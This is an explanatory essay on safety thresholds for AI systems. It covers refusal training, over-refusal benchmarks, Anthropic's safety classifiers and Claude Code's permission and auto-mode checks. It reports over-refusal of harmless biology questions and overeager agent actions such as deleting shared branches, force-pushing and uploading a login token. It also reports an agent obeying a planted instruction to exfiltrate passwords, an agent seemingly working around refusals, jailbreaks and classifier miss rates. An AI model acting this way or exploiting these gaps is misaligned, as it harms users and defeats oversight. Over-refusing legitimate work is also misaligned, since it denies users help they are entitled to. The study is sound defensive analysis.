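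The chemical-plant experiment helps explain the mixed results. Zirk and colleagues gave one group two levels of warning below a full alarm. The full alarm was right 88% of the time, the higher warning 50% and the lower warning 18%. Ten of the 14 students in this group ignored most of the lower warnings, and half responded to nearly all the higher ones, as if they were full alarms. Many in effect used the graded alert as an on-off alert with a stricter threshold. As a group, they distinguished faulty containers from sound ones better than students with the low-threshold alert, but worse than those given a strict on-off alert.

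Zirk and colleagues still see a use for graded alerts, because few companies will want to sell an alarm that deliberately stays silent about possible dangers. A graded alert can report every doubtful case and let people disregard the least likely ones. But the company then depends on users to judge sensibly which alerts to ignore.

### When users set the threshold

Many alarms let users adjust the threshold. This seems reasonable, since users know their workload and the consequences of each error. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) tested how well users do this. Engineering students inspected simulated products with the help of a red or green signal, and could change its threshold after every ten products. The researchers told them how common faults were and how many points they would lose for each error.

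In the first experiment, 72 students lost 120 points for each error of one kind and 50 for each error of the other. When the researchers swapped these penalties, students moved the threshold in the right direction but only about a quarter as far as they should have. They also adjusted too little to changes in how common faults were, unless the screen showed how often a red or green signal would be right at each setting. With that information, they came close to the best adjustment for the fault rate and lost about 8.7 points per product, compared with 11.8 for students without it. The information did not make them respond more to the penalties.

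Many students said they had aimed for about 95% confidence in one kind of result and 85% in the other. Such a target can work when the fault rate is the main thing that changes, but it ignores which error does more damage. In an earlier experiment by Lehto and colleagues, cited by Botzer and colleagues, about 30% of users' adjustments went in the wrong direction, but those users performed almost as well as people whose thresholds a computer had set.

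Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds automatically where possible. Someone would still need to tell the software how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm and, if a person must check the alerts, how many that person has time to check.

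## Chat models: refusals, safety classifiers and over-refusal

The company that runs a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude decides how readily it should turn down a doubtful request. Users can't set this threshold themselves, and it is usually the same for students, scientists and the occasional person who means harm.

Suppose someone asks a chat model which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The model can answer in full and add a caveat about fumes, which is a warning because the user still gets the information. It can answer in part, naming the products to keep apart but leaving out the chemistry. Or it can refuse, which is a block.

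Doctors, pilots and programmers generally want to avoid the dangers they are warned about, but a chat model's user may be the source of the danger. A warning may prevent an accident, but it won't stop someone who wants to make a poisonous gas, so AI companies rely on refusals for the most serious subjects. Refusing an acceptable request is a false block, which researchers call over-refusal.

### How companies make a model refuse

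A language model learns from a vast amount of text, some of it dangerous, and training it to be helpful makes it willing to pass that knowledge on. Companies therefore also train it to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for its o1 and o3 models:

1. A model receives a request together with OpenAI's written policy on that kind of content. It reasons about whether to comply or refuse, and then answers.
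2. A second model discards the answers that break the policy.
3. The model in training learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone, without seeing the policy.
4. The model then practises on further requests and earns a reward when it correctly refuses or complies.

To change how often a chat model refuses, a company has to retrain it or give it new instructions. A separate classifier, which reads the conversation and can stop it, has a threshold that the company can adjust directly. In the first version of Anthropic's classifier system, one classifier read the request and another scored the answer as the model wrote it. If the score rose too high, the system ended the answer.

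Classifiers also catch many jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) that trained refusals miss. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of jailbreaks aimed at information about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 14% of them on its own, but more than 95% with classifiers added. The researchers had chosen jailbreaks that could get harmful answers from a model with no safety training, so the 14% doesn't show how often Claude refused plain requests.

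### Testing models on requests that look dangerous

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, is an early test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a safe prompt that mentions killing a process, which in computing means stopping a program. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, also includes 600 toxic prompts in ten categories alongside its harmless ones. Without the harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on either test.

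A request that mentions killing or poison is more likely than most to be harmful, so a model that reacts to the words alone will often be right. The safe prompts in XSTest are hard because they are exceptions, which a model can recognise only by working out what the user wants.

*FalseReject* (2025) introduced a further test and compared how often eight models refused its harmless prompts and those of earlier tests. Some of the results were:

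| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6% | 23.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2% | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 3.5% | 48.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 18.3% |
| Average of all eight | 12.1% | 6.2% | 40.7% |

For the same models, the average refusal rate was more than six times as high on FalseReject as on OR-Bench. A test's refusal rate depends on how much effort went into finding prompts that would fool a model, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. *TRIDENT* (2025) used 2,000 ordinary questions from each of law, finance and medicine, and every general-purpose model refused fewer than 1% in each field. Llama 3.1 8B, which refused nearly half of the FalseReject prompts, refused at most 0.8% of these.

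Both figures can be true of one model. Suppose it refuses half of all harmless requests that look dangerous and 0.1% of the rest. If one harmless request in 200 looks dangerous, the model refuses about 0.35% of harmless requests overall. But it would refuse about 25% of harmless requests from a toxicologist whose requests look dangerous half the time, and the toxicologist would find it almost unusable despite the low average the company sees.

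Companies now report on over-refusal in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Yet Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology. A low rate of refusals by the model itself in some areas doesn't show how often the whole product will refuse or block users' requests.

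The cards also show that a check can change by moving its threshold or by getting better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. On cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, as if the company had mostly lowered the threshold for refusing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while needlessly refusing fewer harmless ones, which a change of threshold alone could not achieve.

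### Anthropic's classifiers: from 44% of traffic to 0.05%

Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write requests and answers in each category, then trained the classifiers on them.

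Anthropic built its prototype to put security first. It offered outside testers up to $15,000 for getting the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying and submitted 113 reports, but no report had answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it useless as a product.

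The testers did get some answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a beginner who wants to make a weapon needs correct help with many steps. In their simple model, each step succeeds 95% of the time with detailed help and 50% of the time with partial help. They assume that an attacker using a guarded model gets detailed help with 60% of the steps and partial help with the rest, for an average success rate of 77% per step. The chance of completing all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 60% (0.95¹⁰) with an unguarded model and 7% (0.77¹⁰) with a guarded one.

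The real reduction could be smaller, since the steps are not independent and people can recover from mistakes by asking again. Still, a classifier that misses some requests can prevent most of the harm if the user needs many answers. The kernel's verifier is different because one wrongly accepted program can be enough to take over a machine.

To reduce false blocks, the researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless categories and trained new classifiers. In a separate test, including examples from this list improved detection of jailbreaks by over 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to give harmless requests lower scores, which let the researchers reduce the threshold without blocking too many of them.

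They chose the threshold that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false blocks on two sets of test prompts under a cap. The formula for a gate instead sets the threshold by weighing the harm from each of the two errors. A cap is easier to apply, because a company can measure its false blocks but can only guess at the harm a chemical attack would do. But choosing a cap still implies an unstated judgement about how those harms compare.

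The new classifiers covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A version that applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Chemists would have noticed the wrongful blocks more than other users. In a set of 1,000 everyday conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, a test for graduate students, compared with 1.5% of easier ones from another test, MMLU. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

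The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out to reduce this cost, and compared four systems covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious bypasses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
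| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The second system reduced both errors because its classifier had more information. The same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another, and a classifier that receives only the answer can't reliably distinguish the two cases. But this system cost 50% more than the older design.

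The third system saved money by using a cascade. A small classifier screened all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which made the final decision. The small classifier cost a third as much per conversation but ran on ten times as many, so it accounted for 77% of the total cost.

The fourth system replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers the chat model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. This takes almost no computation compared with running a second language model. The system averages the score over neighbouring pieces of text because it can't undo a decision to stop an answer, and a single stray high score would otherwise cause a false block.

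Cunningham and colleagues tried the fourth system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of every million requests, the probe passed about 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused about 500, so over 99% of the probe's flags would not have led to a refusal. Alerts that so rarely required action would soon exhaust a hospital doctor, but a classifier isn't subject to alert fatigue. The probe can therefore flag freely, as Rule B recommends for warnings, and extra flags only increase the computing bill.

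The new refusal rate of 0.05% is well below the 0.38% of 2025, but much of that difference doesn't come from the new design. The older design, with updated settings, already refused only 0.073% of requests in testing. Moving from the third system to the fourth raised refusals by 14 in every 100,000 requests but cut computation by a factor of eight. The fourth system also had the lowest rate of serious bypasses, but one successful bypass is too few to show that it is more secure than the third.

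### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model that decides whether to refuse by judging the request has to guess what the user intends, often from a single sentence. Yuan and colleagues show o3's responses to two versions of a question about igniting fireworks from a distance, both asking for the same technical details. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one, so one of the decisions must have been wrong.

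OpenAI trained GPT-5 by a different method, which it calls safe-completions. The model can answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or refuse with an explanation and suggest safer alternatives. The test is whether the answer itself would make it materially easier to cause harm. On a request for the tactics of car thieves, for example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, it should refuse even information it would otherwise provide.

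In the last stage of training, one model scores each answer for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

With invented scores, three answers to a question that could serve either research or an attack might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
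| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

During training, a dangerous answer receives no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal receives very little. A minor breach of the policy only partly lowers the safety score, so the model also learns to avoid serious mistakes more than minor ones.

A partial answer gives a safety check a third option besides answering fully and refusing, much as ordering a test did in Pauker and Kassirer's model. Suppose that fully answering a malicious user does 100 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse when the chance of malice exceeds about 1%. Now add a partial answer that does a legitimate user 30% as much harm as a refusal and lets a malicious user do 5% as much harm as a full answer. The partial answer is then the best choice whenever the chance of malice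 is between about 0.3% and 12%. This can improve both safety and helpfulness, because some users whom the model would have refused get something useful, and some whom it would have answered in full no longer get the dangerous details.

In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe-completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gap came from the scoring rules, because a bare refusal automatically scored 1 and a refusal with general safety advice scored 2.

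People who judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy gave more independent evidence. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

The method also seems to make unsafe answers less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, OpenAI's graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model, so the difference can't be due to the training method alone. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were also less harmful, although it gave slightly more of them to malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

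Tests of over-refusal have begun to account for partial answers. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) presents a set of 580 prompts and distinguishes partial refusals from full ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to add explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. Like a clearer error message from the kernel's verifier, this makes a false block less harmful.

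A partial answer does not help someone who legitimately needs the details. A virologist who asks why an experiment failed gets little from a general account of virology. A model that reads more carefully can recognize that a question about "killing" a computer process is harmless, but it can't tell from the question alone whether the virologist is honest, because someone with a harmful purpose could send exactly the same request.

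### Biology and cybersecurity safeguards in 2026

To avoid misses, Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had found that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give an attacker help that was not available elsewhere. Anthropic could not yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones precisely enough. Waiting until it could would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

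When the classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable Claude model instead of ending the conversation. With this fallback, a student with a harmless question still gets an answer, perhaps a slightly worse one, and an attacker gets only the help that the weaker model can give. Both effects make a low threshold easier to justify. But the fallback protects the public only as long as the weaker model is too weak to be dangerous.

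How often users saw a fallback depended on what they asked. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded one on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

In August, Anthropic took advice from outside experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, and the company expected users to see far fewer of them on everyday questions about topics such as symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally fired on harmful content, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so the drop could reflect both a better classifier and a higher threshold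 for firing.

Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic also openly follows Rule A by keeping a "safety margin" of questions that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless. It chose a wider margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, but says the updated safeguards still cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

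Anthropic gives vetted professionals models with looser safeguards. Biologists can apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through its Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI similarly planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to testers at first, then extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

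Verification provides information about the user that the request can't. If vetted biologists are, say, a thousand times less likely than anonymous users to be planning an attack, the same formula for weighing errors supports blocking far fewer of their requests. However, the programme moves some errors to the verification stage, which can turn away an independent researcher who has no institution to vouch for them or accept a scientist with bad intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

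OpenAI also treats a flag as a warning or a block depending on how people use the model. Notebookcheck reports that in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra asks the user to review a flagged action before it continues. When another company's software uses Astra through the programming interface, the task stops, perhaps because there may be nobody present to answer a question. Asking the user can help if the model has misunderstood a task, but not if the user is the attacker.

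Anthropic initially made some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible to users, then apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible safeguard has to be broader than an invisible one and causes more false positives.

Users who don't know they have been blocked can't appeal, and won't know to try another model. Saltzer and Schroeder defended refusing by default because someone would notice a wrongful refusal. An invisible safeguard lacks that protection, so it is reasonable for Anthropic to accept more false blocks in order to tell users about them.

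### When many false blocks are worth one miss

When the danger is catastrophic, a classifier that blocks requests can be worth having even if almost all of its refusals are wrong. Suppose answering one request in a million would decisively help someone planning a mass killing, and the classifier blocks 500 requests in a million, including that one, so only one refusal in 500 is right. If each of the other 499 wastes ten minutes of a user's time, users lose about 83 hours in total, which is trivial compared with even one death.

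This reasoning supports the low refusal rates of the 2026 classifiers better than it supports blocking a whole subject. Widening the safety margin always adds false blocks, and the designer should weigh these against the extra attacks it would stop. If a classifier already catches the obviously dangerous requests, refusing questions about school biology as well may add very little protection. A false block can also do much more harm than wasting ten minutes, because Anthropic considers biology and medicine the areas where AI could do the most good. If false blocks delay a treatment, they harm patients who never used the model.

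A miss can also affect people other than its direct victims. In June 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards led to US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and legitimate users lost access too. The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. A company that expects a government to react this way has another reason to prefer false blocks, even if the jailbreak itself would not have hurt anyone.

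In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends the broad safeguards on the grounds that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without them. He argues that a user who gets the weaker Opus model for perhaps 5% of requests should compare this with getting Opus every time, not with getting it for 1% of requests. This is a good argument about the launch, at least for people who mostly ask about topics that don't trigger the safeguards. A biologist whose every question went to Opus gained nothing from the release, but also lost nothing as long as Opus would answer.

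By September, Claude Opus 5.5 had refused, on biosecurity grounds, to explain how a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples works. The method helps laboratories identify the microbes in a sample. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes the test, which was run by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick. Opus 5 answered the same question, as did all four open-weight models they tried, which anyone can download and run.

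Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote the question and graded the answers. He scored Opus 5 at 75%. Two of the open models scored 85% at their highest settings, and one of those answers cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5. One question isn't enough to rank the models, but the result shows how easily a researcher can get around a refusal. Constantinides and Quick advise colleagues in fields that Anthropic's classifiers treat as risky to keep a backup model.

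They also complain that Claude's safeguards were erratic. In the same week, Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and about *k*-mers (short stretches of a genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. If a check blocks textbook questions and lets more sensitive ones through, its designers should be able to reduce false blocks without increasing misses.

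The move to open models weakens the case for blocking in two ways. An attacker can make the same move, so a refusal prevents harm only if the guarded model would have given better help than the best unguarded one. In the formula for a gate, *H* should include only that difference. And if scientists and attackers both leave, Anthropic can no longer see what they are doing, so it can't find misuse like the cases it reported in September.

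Two of the open models scored higher than Opus 5 on the question about patients' samples, so refusing to answer it probably protected nobody. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 needs guarding because it can give an attacker help found nowhere else. If that is right, a broad block on the most dangerous parts of biology makes sense for now, but Anthropic will have to reconsider it whenever a comparable open model appears.

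## Claude Code: permission prompts and the classifier that replaced them

A coding agent's permission checks mostly protect the user from the agent, unlike a chat model's refusals, which mostly protect other people from the user. Claude Code works with a developer's files, passwords and servers, and can do damage even when no one means harm. Anthropic logs such incidents among its own staff. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Developers have good reason to heed warnings about actions like these, so asking them first seemed sensible.

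### Asking before every command

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code's original default was the simplest defence possible: the agent had to ask the user before writing files, running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or using the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were programmers who could read a command and judge its risk. The sample prompt in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows the command and a short description of it. The user can answer yes or no, or approve similar future commands as well.

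Users started paying less attention to permission prompts within weeks. They approved 93% of them by Anthropic's count in March 2026, and 97% by its count in August.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, though, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual requests. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

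*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 programmers who use AI agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the real level of inattention could well be higher.

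About three quarters of them said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is sensible if the prompt makes clear which requests are risky, but many prompts don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

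### How users switched the check off

Unlike doctors, who can only click through drug alerts, programmers who are tired of permission prompts can get rid of them. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that permanently approves matching commands in that repository. Users can also write such rules by hand, or start the agent in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

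By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter rule permits almost as much, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet. 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

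*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent is allowed to do. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a considered preference. A user who approves the same request 20 times and then chooses "always allow" may never have thought carefully about it.

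Some users have lost files as a result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. These figures don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without incident.

This is strong evidence against the half of Rule B that lets a safety check warn freely. Asking about every command led many users to stop paying attention to the requests, including the few that mattered, even though it was meant to be the cautious choice.

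Anthropic first tried to reduce permission prompts with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what the agent can reach. Inside the sandbox, Claude Code can change files in the project folder without asking but has no network access by default. This cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. However, someone has to configure each new tool, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

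### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives most of the decisions to a classifier. An action goes through these steps, as Anthropic's documentation describes them, and stops at the first that settles the matter:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. These can block a command, require a prompt or allow something narrow, such as one test command. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, including those for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
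2. Claude Code allows actions that only read information, and edits to most files in the project folder. Users can normally inspect and undo such edits with version control.
3. Anything else, including most shell commands, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking".
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model gets the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully, and makes the final decision.

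The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision by claiming, for instance, that the user had already approved something. It left out the files and web pages because an attacker can hide instructions in them, a technique called prompt injection.

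Because of this omission, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, adding the missing text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The version that also left out the user's messages had the fewest misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

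The hardest part is deciding what the user has authorised. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares to delete a group of them from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

### A filter that over-flags and a second look

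Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions flagged or blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

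Flagging one harmless action in 12 is acceptable for the filter because a flag only triggers a closer review, as with the lightweight probe in Anthropic's classifiers for chat models. Of 10,000 harmless actions, the filter would flag about 850, and the reasoning stage would then allow about 810 of them. The second stage adds only modest computation because it reads nearly the same text as the first and can reuse most of that work. But if the filter misses a harmful action, the action runs without further review.

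The reasoning stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter caught, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted those extra misses in exchange for far fewer false blocks. It calls the classifier "deliberately conservative", which describes the filter and the consent rules better than the system's final balance of errors.

Both miss rates for real actions come from only 52 cases. A rate of 17% is about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they aren't a random sample and don't include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

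In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tries to force-push, which would overwrite the branch's history on the server. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

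Giving the classifier more information has helped more. In a two-week project, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Among attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It gives no false-block rate for the new version, so part of the gain may come from stricter blocking.

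### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and instructions to look for a safer method, not a way around the block. It then keeps working, so a false block usually leads only to a retry. If the user did want the action, they can approve it from a list of recent blocks.

Auto mode brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This limit is another reason to have the reasoning stage. If every flag from the filter were a block, a harmless session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions, and users would be answering prompts again. The full system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so reaching 20 blocks would take about 5,000 reviewed actions.

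Some sessions run with no user present to approve actions. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end such a session when it reached the limit. By November, according to its documentation, Claude Code still blocked the action but let the agent continue with the rest of its work. This makes a run of false blocks less disruptive, but it also removes a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful.

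Retries carry a risk, because an agent may reach the same harmful result by another route. If an agent tried three versions of a dangerous action, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one would succeed is 43% (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that catches one version will often catch the next, and agents usually choose a safer method instead. The kernel's verifier has a similar problem with people who keep resubmitting a program, but it has the advantage of requiring proof that the program is safe.

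Users can't always tell which kind of retry they are seeing. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, OpenAI's Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer felt it had got around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. An agent told "don't read my passwords file" is still free to look for the password elsewhere, which the user could rule out by saying "don't do anything that needs my password."

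If the classifier fails to give a verdict, for example because the check times out, Claude Code blocks the action. By default, commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder or the root of the disk, skip the classifier, and Claude Code prompts the user in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't answer, Claude Code refuses the command, and after three unanswered prompts it refuses further such commands immediately. Users are more likely to pay attention to a rare prompt about an obvious disaster than to the hundredth request to run a test. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can fail to recognise some of these commands, in which case this protection doesn't apply.

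### Warnings that a model reads

Some of auto mode's warnings go to the agent rather than a person. A separate probe scans web pages, files and other material before the agent reads them. If something looks like a prompt injection, the system passes the material on with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

Blocking at this point could keep the agent from material it needs. A programmer researching prompt injection needs the agent to read examples of it, and a long document may contain one suspicious line among hundreds of useful ones. Letting the agent read the material is also less dangerous than letting it run a command, because the classifier still reviews what the agent does next. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the probe or its warning, persuade the agent to take a harmful action, and then get that action past a classifier that hasn't read the attacker's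 text.

Auto mode makes a similar choice about subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to handle part of a task. The classifier checks the assignment before a subagent starts and can block it. It then reviews each of the subagent's actions. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem at this stage, it only adds a security warning to the top of the report, which the main agent still receives.

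The check on the assignment must be able to block because a subagent treats its instructions as if they came from the user, so an order the main agent invented would look fully authorised from then on. Blocking the finished report, by contrast, could throw away hours of useful work, and any action the main agent takes because of the report must pass the usual checks. If the classifier is unavailable to review the report, the main agent receives it with a note to verify the work. This check therefore fails open, while the check on commands fails closed.

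A model doesn't get tired of warnings as a person does, but it might still ignore a justified warning or throw out useful material because of a false one. Anthropic has not published how often either happens.

In the available test, Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against the whole defence at once. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test can't show how much the warnings added.

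### Blocks that no approval can lift

Auto mode's checks rely heavily on what the user has asked for, which is a weakness when someone deceives the user. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested this by emailing an employee a ready-made prompt and asking them to run it. The prompt included ordinary setup steps, along with an instruction to read the employee's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that checks based on the user's intent could not catch this, because the user had typed the instruction.

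Auto mode now has a "hard" block on sending private data outside, and the user's approval can't lift it. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard blocks.

Most other blocks are "soft", meaning the user can lift them by specifically approving the action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers only one action, and the agent needs permission again for the next.

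The two kinds of block reflect different reasons for being unsure. Whether to allow a force-push depends mainly on what the user wants, which the user can confirm. Confirmation doesn't help with stolen passwords, because the user's approval is what the attacker has obtained. A hard block will sometimes stop a legitimate transfer, but the user can still carry it out by hand in a few minutes. The block also works only if the classifier recognises the leak, and it failed to do so in 5.7% of the artificial cases in March.

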